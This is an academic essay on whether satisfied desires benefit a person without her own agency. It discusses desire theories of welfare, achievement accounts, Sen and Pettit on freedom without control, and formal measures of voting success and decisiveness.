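The desire theorist Mark Overvold proposed that a desire bears on a person's welfare only if what she desires could not be the case at a given time unless she existed at that time. The desire to play the cello well passes this test, but Parfit's desire that the stranger recover fails because the stranger could recover even if Parfit did not exist. Abigail's desire about the Senate also fails, as does any desire about what happens after one's death.

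Overvold's test excludes some desires that seem to matter to people's welfare. Heathwood's example is a fan who hopes for her team's victory as intently as she hopes for anything about herself. Her team could win without her existing, so on this test its victory does not benefit her. The test also excludes a mother's desire that her son recover.

Barrett, drawing on the philosopher David Velleman, adds that the test also admits too many desires. The desire to do my duty passes because "I do my duty" can be true only if I exist. If someone wants above all to do his duty and loses his health doing it, the test counts the satisfaction of that desire as a gain in welfare, although most of us would call the whole thing a sacrifice.

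Parfit had suggested a looser version, on which only desires about one's own life count. Lukas replies that Parfit could have wanted to live in a world in which the stranger recovers. That desire is at least nominally about Parfit's own life, but anyone who thought the original desire for the stranger's recovery irrelevant will think the same of this one. Lukas admits that this can look like a verbal trick, but he knows of no plausible account of "about his own life" that would exclude the new desire, and he leaves it to the restriction's defenders to find one.

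Barrett thinks we should ask for whose sake the person has the desire. A father can want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and she would have reason to resent his wanting it for his own. On Barrett's account, a desire has four parts: the person who has it, what she desires, how strongly she desires it, and the person for whose sake she desires it. He holds that a person benefits only from getting what she wants for her own sake, and that she benefits more the more strongly she wants it. Parfit wanted the stranger's recovery for the stranger's sake, so it does not benefit Parfit. A fan may want her team to win for her own sake, in which case the win benefits her.

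Devoted parents are a harder case for this view. Heathwood thinks they sometimes benefit when their children flourish, and that some of the desires involved are altruistic. On Barrett's rule, a mother who wants her son to flourish purely for his sake gains nothing when that desire is satisfied. Barrett can say that most parents want this for both their own sake and their child's, since he allows mixtures. The rule may also seem circular, because "for my own sake" sounds like "because it would be good for me". Barrett avoids the circle by treating "for my own sake" as a basic feature of desires that needs no such definition, but the rule is still hard to apply when someone cannot say for whose sake she wants something.

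None of these rules about a desire's subject or target requires the person to do anything. For example, a bride can want sunshine on her wedding day for her own sake, even though she has no control over the weather.

### Achievements and windfalls

Achievement-based accounts of welfare, by contrast, give a role to what the person does. *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* (Portmore 2007) describes a family of such accounts. Their defenders think that achieving a goal can add to a person's welfare beyond what she would have gained from the same result by luck and what the effort was worth to her anyway.

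Portmore holds that a person has a goal only if she intends to bring it about through her own efforts. She may want an immortal soul, but she can't have the goal of possessing one. She achieves a goal only if her efforts are at least part of the reason it comes about. In Portmore's example, a man starts a company to get rich. The company goes bankrupt, and then an uncle dies and leaves him millions. He has the riches he was striving for, but he hasn't achieved his goal, because his efforts didn't bring them about.

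Achievement in this sense requires influence but not control. The man whose company succeeds could not have ensured this by his own choice, since he also needed customers. Abigail might help achieve a Republican majority by canvassing, although no choice of hers could guarantee it.

Defenders disagree about which goals count. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon counts only rational ones, while Keller (2004) counts any goal, even an irrational or immoral one. In Scanlon's example, which Lukas quotes, getting your wish about the chemical composition of a distant star would not normally contribute to your well-being, but it might if you were an astronomer who had spent your life on a theory that the star's composition would confirm or refute.

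Keller and Portmore also disagree about what makes one achievement worth more than another. Portmore imagines two men, Abe and Bert, who want the same thing equally badly and will learn in a year whether they have got it. Abe believes his only chance is to press a button on his TV remote once this evening, while Bert believes his only chance is to press one for an hour a day all year. Both have equally good reason for their beliefs. Success seems to matter more for Bert. Keller would explain this by the effort Bert put in, and Portmore by what Bert gave up, because success redeems that sacrifice.

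Achievement accounts can easily deny that Parfit benefits from the stranger's recovery, since he did nothing to bring it about. Lukas therefore changes the story so that the recovery is one of Parfit's central aims and Parfit offers the stranger some encouraging words. A few days later, Parfit dies while enrolling in medical school to help more. Years afterwards the stranger, deeply depressed, remembers the words, starts taking his medicine and recovers. Parfit has achieved his aim without ever knowing it. Lukas can't see why anyone who denied that Parfit benefited in the first story should think that he benefits in this one.

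In the second story, though, Parfit saved a man's life. One could think that saving the man makes Parfit's life better for Parfit himself, and that merely wishing the man well does not.

Achievement accounts have more trouble with unearned goods. Suppose a boy has meningitis, and doctors cure him with antibiotics while his mother sits in the corridor. She wants his recovery more than anything, but she does not achieve it. If a satisfied desire benefits a person only when she helps to satisfy it, the recovery is worth nothing to her in its own right. It seems wrong that it would be worth something to her in its own right only if she had, say, spotted the rash and called the ambulance.

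A defender can reply that she gains in other ways, because she is relieved and can go on bringing up her son, which is one of her goals. But she would feel just as relieved if the doctors had lied to her. And the second gain isn't available to a mother who gave up her son for adoption years ago, has no part in his upbringing and learns that he has recovered. His recovery still seems good for her own life as well as for his.

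Most defenders of achievement avoid this problem because they don't require achievement for every benefit. Portmore notes that Scanlon and Keller count other things as benefits, such as pleasure. They can agree that the mother in the corridor is far better off for her son's recovery, much as G. A. Cohen insisted that people benefit from goods they receive passively. They need only add that the mother who called the ambulance has something more. So of the restrictions considered here, only achievement would make a person's own agency a condition of benefit, and its defenders mostly use it to explain an extra benefit instead.

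### A machine that produces results

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes an experience machine that would give its user any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. People who refuse to plug in often say they want to do things and that the machine would give them only the feeling of doing them. Lukas counts this in favour of desire theories, since the machine leaves those desires frustrated.

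Later in the same discussion, Nozick imagines a result machine, which produces in the world any result that its user would have produced. If she would have planted an orchard, the machine produces a real orchard, and real people eat the apples. Nozick still finds such machines disturbing because they live our lives for us.

Whether the result machine satisfies a preference depends on what the preference is for. Suppose a woman wants there to be a good history of her village. If the machine prints one exactly as she would have written it, she has what she wanted. Suppose instead that she wants to write the history herself. This is a process preference, and the machine has made writing the history impossible, or at least pointless. Her preference is frustrated in the ordinary way, because what she wanted is not the case. We can explain this without adding a rule that preferences in general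 are satisfied only by the person's own efforts.

People often want a result and also want to bring it about themselves, and they may have to trade one desire against the other. If her desire that the history exist has an intensity of 9 and her desire to write it has an intensity of 4, using the machine gives her 9 − 4 = 5. Writing the history herself gives her 13 if she succeeds and −13 if she fails, so it is the better prospect only if her chance of finishing is above 18/26, or about 69 per cent. Below that, she does better by her own standards to use the machine, even though she would have liked to be the author. In laboratory experiments, some people give up money to make a decision themselves, which suggests that people will sometimes pay to satisfy preferences of this sort.

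Process preferences explain many of the cases that make achievement look important. If the man with the bankrupt company and the rich uncle wanted only to be rich, he will feel after inheriting that things have turned out well, but if he wanted to build a business, that desire remains unmet. Portmore would add that he may have given up a great deal for the company, and that a windfall does not redeem those sacrifices. But a man who missed his children's early years for a business very probably wants that sacrifice not to have been for nothing, so his preferences may explain this too.

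To separate the two explanations, imagine a woman who has no such wishes and is content to let the result machine run her whole life. She gets every result she would have produced, though none of it is her work. A desire theory implies that she lacks nothing. Nozick's complaint seems to apply to her more than to anyone, because she has handed over her entire life. Someone who thinks she is missing something must say that doing things is good for people whether or not they want to do them. That is a reason to reject the desire theory of welfare, but her preferences are still all satisfied. Control can be part of what a person wants, and perhaps it is also good for her in its own right, but neither makes it necessary for satisfying preferences in general.

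### What exactly is good for the person

Suppose the mother in the corridor does benefit because she wanted her son to recover. It is still unclear whether the good thing is the recovery itself or the combination of her wanting it and its happening. The philosophers Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jan Österberg debated this question in a joint paper. Rabinowicz located the value in the object a person prefers, and Österberg in the satisfaction of the preference.

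Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, sides with Rabinowicz. He borrows a character named Ronnie, who likes dancing and hears that there will be dancing at a party. Ronnie is drawn to the dancing and, unless he is very odd, not to the more complicated situation in which he wants to dance and does. On the object view, Ronnie's desire explains why dancing is good for him, but the desire is not part of what is good for him.

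Lukas uses the combination view to defend the unrestricted theory against the objection that the stranger's recovery has nothing to do with Parfit. He agrees that this is true of the recovery on its own. But he thinks the combination of Parfit wanting the recovery and the recovery happening is good for Parfit, and Parfit is plainly part of that combination.

A person's welfare is the same on both views as long as her preferences stay fixed. Van Weelden accepts this for the simple versions he discusses, though he mentions that the views might differ about prospects that never come about. One such prospect would be a change in the preferences themselves. Suppose a council could replace a park with a car park and also make a resident want the car park as strongly as she now wants the park. On the combination view, wanting a car park and having one is as good for her as wanting a park and having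 one. Someone who holds the object view, and who judges by her present preferences, can say that the council would take away something good for her and give her nothing good in exchange. He can therefore object to changing people's preferences to fit their circumstances. The resident's own agency is not part of the good on either view, unless agency is what she wanted.

### Preferences as evidence of welfare

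In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson argue that preferences are only evidence of what is good for people, and that welfare does not consist in satisfying them, restricted or not. The evidence is reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Abigail's preference about the Senate fails the first condition because she isn't thinking of her own interests. A thirsty walker who wants to drink from a stream, not knowing that it is poisoned, fails the second.

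Heathwood recounts that A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, took welfare to consist of states of consciousness. Because he needed something measurable, Pigou proposed to measure welfare indirectly, through the money that reflects people's desires. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and defined welfare by the desires Pigou had used to measure it. John Harsanyi, for example, wrote in 1977 that the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences.

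The difference affects how one would measure welfare. Suppose a town keeps its park open, and 60 of its 100 adults wanted this for its own sake. Of these 60 adults, 45 know the park is open, 25 also wanted to walk there themselves and do so, and 4 ran the campaign that persuaded the council.

On the unrestricted theory, the open park benefits all 60 people, by amounts that depend on how strongly they wanted it. Someone who requires awareness would count only the 45 who know it is open. Overvold would count the 25 who walk there, because they must exist to do so. If achievement were a condition of all benefit, only the 4 campaigners would gain. Hausman and McPherson would ask what an open park does for people's lives instead of counting satisfied preferences. They could treat the 25 walkers' preferences as good evidence of this, because the walkers know the park and were thinking of their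 own use of it.

Economists who assess public projects often ask what people would pay for them. If a household would pay £50 a year to protect a distant forest it will never visit, an economist who defines welfare as preference satisfaction can record £50 of benefit to that household. On the evidential view, the £50 shows that the household cares about the forest but is poor evidence that protecting it makes the household better off.

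A person's preferences about things beyond her control will often be weak evidence of what would be good for her. Many of them concern other people, and someone whose decision won't affect the outcome has little reason to find out whether she would gain from it. But lack of control doesn't itself make the evidence weak. A patient may have no say in which of two drugs her hospital buys, but know from experience that one of them makes her sick. Her preference for the other is then strong evidence of what would be good for her.

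## Arguments about freedom when others do the choosing

A mother can benefit from her son's recovery even though the doctors did all the work. It is harder to say whether people can also be free because of what others do, since most of us think of freedom as something a person exercises for herself. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued in 1983 that this view is too narrow. He described an unconscious patient who had not wanted a certain treatment. Her doctors thought the treatment would improve her chance of recovering, but they withheld it because they knew her wishes. Sen thought the doctors had served her liberty, although she could not control anything.

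### Liberty without control

The case belongs to a debate about the "liberal paradox", a theorem Sen had published in 1970 about rules for turning individual preferences into a social ranking. The theorem is that no such rule can work for every combination of preferences, rank x above y whenever everyone prefers x to y, and also make at least two people each decisive over some matter in their own personal sphere.

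In *Capability and Freedom*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) distinguishes two readings of "decisive". On the narrow reading, a person is decisive between A and B only if she can choose between them. On the wide reading, she is also decisive if what she would have chosen determines which happens.

The theorem holds on both readings, but Sen preferred the wide one as an account of liberty. "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate," he wrote. He called the patient's kind of liberty "indirect". In his everyday example, someone who doesn't want to be mugged gains liberty when the police keep the streets safe, although the police exercise the control.

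Pettit requires that "what she would have chosen" express a disposition to choose that the patient has now, which he calls her preference. If the doctors did what she would choose if she were braver, they would be giving power to someone she is not. The patient's preference matches her evaluation, because she would refuse the treatment on the grounds that having it is worse. Preference and evaluation differ for someone like the man who longs for his sister's forgiveness but would never throw the switch that produces it.

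### Cohen's two objections

Sen also proposed the capability approach, a way to judge how people are faring by what they are able to do and be, such as being well fed, moving about freely or taking part in public life. He calls these doings and beings "functionings", and a person's capability is her freedom to achieve them.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen criticised this approach in *Equality of What?* (1993) and again in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), a review of one of Sen's books. He agreed with Sen that we should look at what goods do for people, rather than at how many goods they own or how much pleasure they get from them. But goods often benefit people without any action on their part. Food nourishes babies who are fed by others, a drip can feed an adult, and people who live where there is no malaria escape the disease without any effort. Cohen thought Sen's talk of capability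 made well-being too "athletic". In a line that Pettit quotes, he wrote that it "overestimates the place of freedom and activity in well-being".

Cohen also objected to how the word "freedom" is used. Suppose a government drains a swamp, and the villagers nearby, who had no say in it, are now free from malaria. If this counts as an increase in their freedom because they like the result, then anything that turns out as a person wishes makes her freer. Cohen distinguished two values in a successful exercise of freedom, that the world conforms to a person's will and that she is the one who makes it conform, and the villagers have only the first.

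Olsaretti (2005) describes Cohen's two objections as a dilemma for Sen, in which either his definition of freedom is too broad or his view of well-being is too active. Sen replied that "athleticism was never intended" and that other people's choices can greatly help a person to live as she would like. This answers the objection that his view of well-being is too active, but only by relying on the broad definition of freedom, to which Cohen also objects.

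### Getting something because one prefers it

Pettit agrees with Cohen that satisfying a person's preferences isn't enough to make her free, even if she gets what she wants every time. He doesn't defend Sen against Cohen's charge that Sen sometimes treated it as enough. Instead, he proposes that a free person's preference must be decisive, and he works out what this requires.

First, the person must get what she prefers because she prefers it. The unconscious patient meets this condition, since her doctors withheld the treatment only because she did not want it. If they had withheld it because the hospital had run out of the drug, she would have got the same result by luck.

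Her preference can help to explain the result even if the people who act on it don't care about her. They might follow her instructions, or guess what she wants and fear dismissal if they guess wrong. They might also be trying to please someone else whose tastes match hers, provided she goes along with this arrangement only because it gets her what she wants.

This condition is too weak by itself. Suppose a father will pay for his daughter to study medicine if she wants to, but will pay for nothing if she prefers art school. She wants to study medicine, and he pays because she does. Her preference has made a difference, but a preference for art school would not have got her what she wanted. Pettit therefore requires that her preference be decisive whatever its content, so that she gets whichever option she prefers.

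### The contented prisoner

Pettit's main argument for this requirement, for which he cites Isaiah Berlin, is about people who change what they want. A prisoner wants to leave and can't. If getting what he wanted were enough to make him free, he could become free by coming to like prison, even while the door stayed locked. Since that is absurd, his freedom must depend partly on what would happen if he wanted to leave.

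The contented prisoner does get what he prefers, so the argument implies only that satisfaction and freedom are different things.

The social theorist Jon Elster examined preferences like the prisoner's in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it forms without the person intending it, because the alternative is out of reach. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as the Stoics recommended, and from learning. Someone who has lived in both the town and the country and now prefers the town has learned something, and she wouldn't go back to preferring the country merely because she could no longer live in town. Elster thought it odd to judge the justice of social arrangements by how well they satisfy wants that a lack of options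 has shaped.

The way a preference formed affects how far we should trust it as a guide to someone's good. But it makes no difference to Pettit's requirement, because a Stoic who has carefully trained himself to love his cell is still locked in.

Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, gives a less extreme example. A disabled man who can't move about freely has resigned himself to this and takes pleasure in small mercies. Measures of happiness or satisfied desire would miss what he lacks. We couldn't tell from such a man's contentment alone whether he was resigned or had simply found things he liked better than going out, but Sen's point holds either way, because he still couldn't go out if he wanted to.

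In standard consumer theory, a shopper who would buy the same basket anyway is no worse off when every other basket disappears from the shop. Sen disagrees, and compares fasting with starving. A person who fasts goes without food he could have eaten. If the food runs out, he eats no less than before, but he can no longer fast. Sen suggests writing the option as x/S, meaning "x chosen from the set S", so that choosing x from a larger set and choosing it from a smaller one are different options.

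On this description, the man who wanted to fast had a process preference: he wanted to go without food by his own choice. Once the food is gone, that preference is frustrated in the ordinary way. But the contented prisoner may have no such preference. If he has none, then like the woman content with Nozick's result machine, he lacks something only if freedom is good for him whether or not he wants it.

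### The generous ruler

Pettit's last requirement is that a person's preference must not be decisive merely because of someone else's favour. He imagines a ruler, rich from oil, who decides on a whim to spend his income on his poor subjects. They get plentiful food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment in the best foreign hospitals. Nobody has to use any of this, so each subject's preference decides whether she gets schooling. But the ruler can stop providing it whenever he likes.

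Pettit argues that the subjects are much better off than before but are not free in these matters. He again argues from adaptation. Suppose a woman has annoyed the ruler and he has cut her off. If the ruler's favour were enough to make her free, she could free herself by learning to flatter him, or by ceasing to mind that she has to. Pettit finds this as hard to believe as the idea that the prisoner could free himself by adapting.

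He links this requirement to an older "republican" tradition, which holds that a person with a master is unfree, even if the master is kind and never interferes. Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, recounts Pettit's example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband lets her do almost anything she likes, and although he bans macaroons, she hides them in her skirts. But her liberty still depends on his permission. Qizilbash points out that this marriage also involves adaptation, because Nora tells her husband at the end that she came to share his tastes, or pretended to.

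To put Pettit's requirements in symbols, let o(p, g) be the outcome when a woman's preference is p and the people with power over her have attitude g. Her preference is satisfied if o(p, g) = p for her actual preference and their actual attitude. It is decisive whatever its content if o(A, g) = A and o(B, g) = B, given their actual attitude. It is decisive without anyone's favour if both equations hold for every attitude they might come to have. Hardly anyone could fully meet this standard. Pettit accepts that independence from favour comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for others to impose their will, and that where to draw the line is a matter of judgement.

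Critics might say that food and schooling matter far more than the power to refuse them. Pettit admits that the freedom to starve can look like a luxury, and he rests his case mainly on the ruler's power. But someone worried only about that power might be content with benefits that nobody could withdraw or refuse. Pettit replies that whoever can stop people opting out can presumably also stop them opting in. This isn't obviously true, because a constitution could require a government to run schools and make children attend them without letting any official turn a child away.

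### Letting an arrangement run

On Pettit's account, a person's preference can be decisive without her keeping watch over everyone who acts for her. It is enough that she has virtual control, which means that she lets an arrangement run because it gives her what she wants, and would change it if it stopped doing so. Freedom can therefore require a decisive preference without requiring the athletic life that Cohen complained of.

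Suppose a woman leaves her savings in a fund that avoids tobacco companies. She gives the managers no orders, and they have never heard of her. She reads the yearly statement, sees that the fund still avoids tobacco, and does nothing. If it started buying tobacco shares, she would move her money. Her preference has no active effect while the fund avoids tobacco, but it explains why she keeps her money there. If she never opened the statements, or couldn't afford the exit fee, she would only be lucky that the fund's policy suited her.

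In a later chapter, *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009), Pettit treats the distinction between active and virtual control as independent of that between direct and indirect control. A man who walks home by habit, and would correct himself if he took a wrong turning, has direct but virtual control. A client who dictates each change to her solicitor has indirect but active control.

Pettit thinks that governments in a democracy may similarly respect people's preferences because they fear the public's reaction, because campaigners press them to, or because the rules expose politicians to the effects of their own laws. He defends Sen's example of the police in the same way, arguing that the police prevent street crime because citizens generally want them to, and that if the police stopped, citizens would make them change their ways.

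The defence works for citizens as a group, but it is much weaker for any one of them. If a single resident wanted more muggings, the police would carry on as before, so her preference is not decisive in the way the patient's was. Pettit claims only that such cases approximate indirect freedom, at a modest level and in a collective form. Measures used in the study of voting can quantify one person's share of the group's influence.

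### Volunteers and servants

Sen accepted only some of Pettit's help. He first replied in 2001 and returned to the subject in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), where, Qizilbash notes, he read Pettit as raising a serious objection. His reply compares three situations for a disabled woman who can't leave her house on her own.

In the first case, nobody helps her and she stays indoors. In the second, volunteers always help, so she can go out whenever she wants. In the third, she can also go out whenever she wants, because she has well-paid servants who have to obey her.

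On the republican view, the woman is free to go out only when she has servants, because volunteers could stop coming. Sen thinks she is free to go out with volunteers too. He objects that the republican view puts being helped by volunteers in the same class as being stuck at home, despite the enormous difference between them. The capability approach captures that difference but treats volunteers and servants alike. Sen thinks freedom has several aspects and that the republican view has a "single focus". Qizilbash doubts that Pettit would mind this criticism, since Pettit openly says that he has narrowed the elastic word "freedom" for his own purposes.

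Qizilbash suggests that the capability approach, too, can sometimes distinguish between the volunteers and the servants. If the woman can't keep her self-respect while relying on charity, the volunteers give her mobility but she loses something else she values. She has a preference for going out and a preference for not depending on anyone's kindness to do so, and only the servants satisfy both. But another woman might like the volunteers' company and not feel humiliated.

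Dependence on goodwill also differs from unreliability. Suppose the volunteers turn up on 99 days out of 100, and the servants, who sometimes fall ill, on 95. The volunteers then more often satisfy the woman's preference for going out. Pettit would still object to her dependence on them, because he allows that his ruler will very probably stay generous but denies that this makes the subjects free. His requirement concerns who has the power to stop, which can matter even if nobody uses that power.

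Some historical evidence suggests that such power can matter a great deal. In his 1987 lecture, Sen pointed out that India had had no famine since independence in 1947, although it had no more food per head than a typical country in sub-Saharan Africa. He credited early government relief, which a free press and opposition parties forced governments to provide. China had no free press or opposition parties, and its famine of 1958–61 killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people.

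Yet China did better in ordinary years because its government provided food and health care widely. Sen calculated that India would have had about 3.3 million fewer deaths in 1981 at Chinese death rates. At that pace, India's extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine every nine years. The two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to settle the matter, but it fits the example of the volunteers. People who can't hold their government to account may get more of what they want for long periods, but they have less protection when it fails them.

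### Control as an aim of policy

Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, thinks Cohen's dilemma arises from confusing what makes a person's life go well with what a just government should secure for people. She agrees with Cohen that people benefit from things they had no part in achieving, and that freedom requires control, by which she means Pettit's decisive preference rather than choice alone. On her reading, the capability approach is a guide to policy, so it can make control a public aim without implying that control is part of well-being.

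Begon sees "freedom from malaria" as a means to capabilities rather than a capability itself, because nobody can have a secure chance of good health while surrounded by the disease. This gives governments good reason to get rid of malaria, but Begon adds that the people affected should decide whether to do it. She compares this to sterilisation. A woman may choose to be sterilised and so permanently give up the option of having children. A government that forces sterilisation on her to limit the population wrongs her, both because she may have wanted children and because it fails to respect her as someone capable of deciding.

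Begon goes further than Pettit. She imagines a ruler who sets up a health service and then hands it to an independent body that he can't influence. Nobody's treatment depends on his favour, so Pettit would count the people as free. Begon thinks they still lack something important, because they had no say in whether to have a health service. She thinks they need what she calls a collective capability, in which a democratic process counts everyone's preferences equally.

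Begon accepts that one vote among millions gives a person very little control. She replies that control in politics is meant to ensure that governments treat people with respect, not that people get the result they want. A voter on the losing side has not been insulted, but a government that imposes a policy without consulting anyone insults all its citizens, including those who would have voted for it.

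She also limits what a majority may decide. The group should consist of the people affected, it should decide only matters that necessarily affect the group, and individuals should remain free to make their own decisions in central parts of life. Suppose a vaccine works only if most people take it, and the disease it prevents is serious but rarely fatal. A majority could make the vaccine compulsory if it had no side effects, but probably not if it made half of those who took it infertile.

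Begon's position is consistent, and it explains how someone can be glad that a dictator ended malaria while objecting to how he did it. Its weak point is the claim about insult. A villager whose children no longer fall ill may not feel insulted, and Begon offers no separate argument for people who don't already care about autonomy. Collective capability, as she describes it, also gives each citizen influence and equal standing rather than control, and in a large electorate the equal standing may well matter more to the citizen than the influence.

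Olsaretti defends Sen in another way, which Begon rejects. Olsaretti argues that a good state such as health adds to a person's well-being only if she endorses it, and that people are most likely to endorse what they have freely chosen. Begon objects that freedom would then matter only while it was the best way to produce endorsement. Olsaretti counts a person as endorsing something if nobody forces it on her. Begon thinks this could include cases of brainwashing, in which case a government that could brainwash people well enough would no longer need to give them choices.

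### The park under Pettit's tests

The resident who prefers the park to be open rather than closed gets what she prefers in all five cases described earlier. The cases differ in which of Pettit's requirements they meet, as follows.

| How the park stays open | Does it stay open because she prefers it? | Would it have closed if she had preferred that? | Is her say independent of others' goodwill? |
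|---|---|---|---|
| She decides | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the law protects her ownership |
| She instructs trustees | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she can enforce her instructions |
| Officials follow her preference | Yes | Yes | Only if they can't safely ignore her |
| Officials happen to agree | No | No | She has no say to protect |
| Someone changes her preference | No | No | She has no say to protect |

The resident who instructs trustees may never speak to them again. She still has virtual control over whether the park stays open, as long as she would find out if they planned to close it and could stop them. She doesn't need to know how they pay the gardeners.

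If officials follow her preference because they are fond of her, she is like the ruler's subjects, and new officials could end the arrangement. If she has a legal right to decide the park's future and the officials are carrying out her decision, she is nearly as free as an owner. Most residents have neither the officials' fondness nor such a right, and at best the officials count each resident's preference along with everyone else's.

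The bottom two rows still match, although the publicity campaign seems more objectionable than a coincidence. Another of Begon's conditions can distinguish them. She thinks people should form their choices without coercion, knowing the relevant facts, in a clear emotional state and after careful thought. If the campaign invented a flood risk to win the resident over, her new preference fails this condition. But if it told her the truth about the floodwater and she thought it over, her preference may be as sound as one she reached alone. She still wouldn't have a decisive preference about the park, because the council would have kept it open whatever she came to think.

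## Formal measures of satisfaction and influence

Pettit's tests have yes-or-no answers. The park either would or would not have closed if the resident had wanted it closed. But most people's influence over a shared decision is a matter of degree, and voting researchers have tried to quantify it. They have also measured how often people get the results they vote for. For decades, many treated the two as a single quantity because, in the case they studied most, anyone who knows one number can calculate the other.

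### Success, decisiveness and luck

The political theorist Brian Barry separated the two in 1980, in an article called "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?". Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definitions. Luck is a person's chance of getting what she wants if she makes no effort, and decisiveness is how much that chance goes up if she tries. Together they make up a person's overall chance of getting what she wants, which Barry called success:

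success = decisiveness + luck

In Lukes and Haglund's example of luck, Mexico gets what it wants more often than Costa Rica because its interests coincide more closely with those of the United States. This makes Mexico luckier but no more powerful. Barry used the word "power" only for the amount of opposition a person can overcome. On his account, a person's decisiveness can change without any change in her power, just because other people change their minds.

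The economists Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano later developed a more general framework, which *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) uses to state the equation for any yes-or-no vote. Call the set of people who vote yes S. The voting rule is a list, W, of the sets S that are enough to pass a proposal. Let p(S) be the probability that exactly the people in S vote yes. For a voter i, there are then three quantities:

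- Ωᵢ, her success, is the probability that the result is the one she voted for. It is the sum of p(S) over every S in which she votes yes and the proposal passes, plus every S in which she votes no and it fails.
- Φᵢ, her decisiveness, is the probability that she gets the result she voted for and would not have got it if she alone had voted the other way.
- Λᵢ, her luck, is the probability that she gets the result she voted for and would have got the same result if she alone had voted the other way.

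A voter succeeds when the outcome matches her vote, whether or not her vote was crucial to it. Her probability of success (Ωᵢ) is therefore the probability that she succeeds and her vote is crucial (Φᵢ) plus the probability that she succeeds and it is not (Λᵢ), so Ωᵢ = Φᵢ + Λᵢ. This holds for any voting rule and however people tend to vote.

Suppose three sisters, Ana, Bea and Clara, decide by majority whether to sell a cottage. Each is equally likely to vote yes or no, whatever the others do. Half the time Bea and Clara disagree, and Ana's vote decides the outcome. The rest of the time they agree, and Ana votes with them in half of those cases. Her decisiveness is therefore 1/2, her luck is 1/4 and her success is 3/4.

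Barry would have divided the 3/4 differently. Van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, point out that he defines luck as the chance of getting what you want if you do nothing, while Laruelle and Valenciano define it as the chance of getting what you want when you vote but your vote wasn't needed. If Ana stayed at home and a coin broke any tie, she would get what she wanted half the time, a quarter because both sisters agreed with her and a quarter because the coin fell her way. Voting raises her chance from 1/2 to 3/4, so in Barry's terms her luck is 1/2 and her decisiveness is 1/4. Later writers on voting have mostly used Laruelle and Valenciano's version, which doesn't depend on what happens when someone abstains.

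### How two quantities came to look like one

The best-known measures of voting assume that every pattern of votes is equally likely. With n voters there are 2ⁿ patterns, so each has probability 1/2ⁿ. A voter's success under this assumption is her Rae index, after the political scientist Douglas Rae, who proposed it for simple rules in 1969. Her decisiveness is her Banzhaf index, after the lawyer John Banzhaf, who published it in 1965, although Lionel Penrose had the idea in 1946. In 1979 Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley showed that the two indices are related:

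2Ωᵢ = 1 + Φᵢ

The relation follows from comparing, for each way Bea and Clara might vote, the two patterns that differ only in Ana's vote. If her vote is decisive, she gets her way in both. If it isn't, the result is the same in both, so she gets her way in exactly one. When the two patterns are equally likely, she gets her way every time she is decisive and half the time when she is not. So Ωᵢ = Φᵢ + ½(1 − Φᵢ), and doubling both sides gives 2Ωᵢ = 1 + Φᵢ. For the cottage, 2 × 3/4 = 1 + 1/2.

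If Ana tends to vote as her sisters do, the argument fails, because she succeeds more than half the time when her vote isn't crucial. *Success versus decisiveness* proves that the relation holds for every voting rule only if all voting patterns are equally likely. The proof begins by comparing a unanimity rule, which requires all three sisters to vote yes for a sale, with a rule that ignores Ana and requires only Bea and Clara to vote yes. The rules give different results only when Ana alone votes no. The probability of that pattern is q, and the probability that all three vote yes is r.

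Switching from unanimity to the rule that ignores Ana's vote lowers her success by q, since she now loses when she alone votes no. It lowers her decisiveness by q + r, because under unanimity her vote was crucial both when she alone voted no and when everyone voted yes. If 2Ωᵢ = 1 + Φᵢ holds under both rules, then 2q = q + r, so q = r. Similar comparisons show that any two patterns that differ in only one person's vote must be equally likely. We can turn any pattern into any other by changing one vote at a time, so all patterns must be equally likely.

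Dubey and Shapley's result is correct, but it encouraged people to forget the assumption behind it. Their paper described the Rae index as "nothing but the Banzhaf index in disguise", and as late as 2004 Madeleine Hosli and Moshé Machover called the two concepts "virtually identical". According to *Successful Voting in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings* (Hörner, Mayer and Napel, 2025), researchers commonly saw success as a trivial corollary of power, so the large literature on bodies such as the UN Security Council concentrates on decisiveness.

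Assuming that all voting patterns are equally likely lets us judge a voting rule without knowing who will use it, but it is a poor way to estimate how often an actual person will get what she wants. Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, calculates what happens when votes are correlated. In a majority vote among 1,000,001 people who vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, each person's decisiveness is about 0.0008 and her success barely exceeds 1/2. Now suppose the voters share a mood, represented by a number t drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each votes yes with probability t. Each person's decisiveness falls to about one in a million, but her success rises to about 3/4. The shared mood makes her likely to vote with the majority, and it also means the vote is rarely close enough for her to change the result.

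Real votes can be much more correlated than this. Hörner and colleagues examined nearly 800 votes that the Council of the European Union took from 2017 to 2024 on matters needing only a qualified majority. About 81 per cent of the motions would also have passed under a unanimity rule. If 27 governments each voted by tossing a coin, they would all vote yes about once in 134 million votes. The 81 per cent figure doesn't show that the governments lacked influence, since negotiators often settle controversial questions in private before a formal vote.

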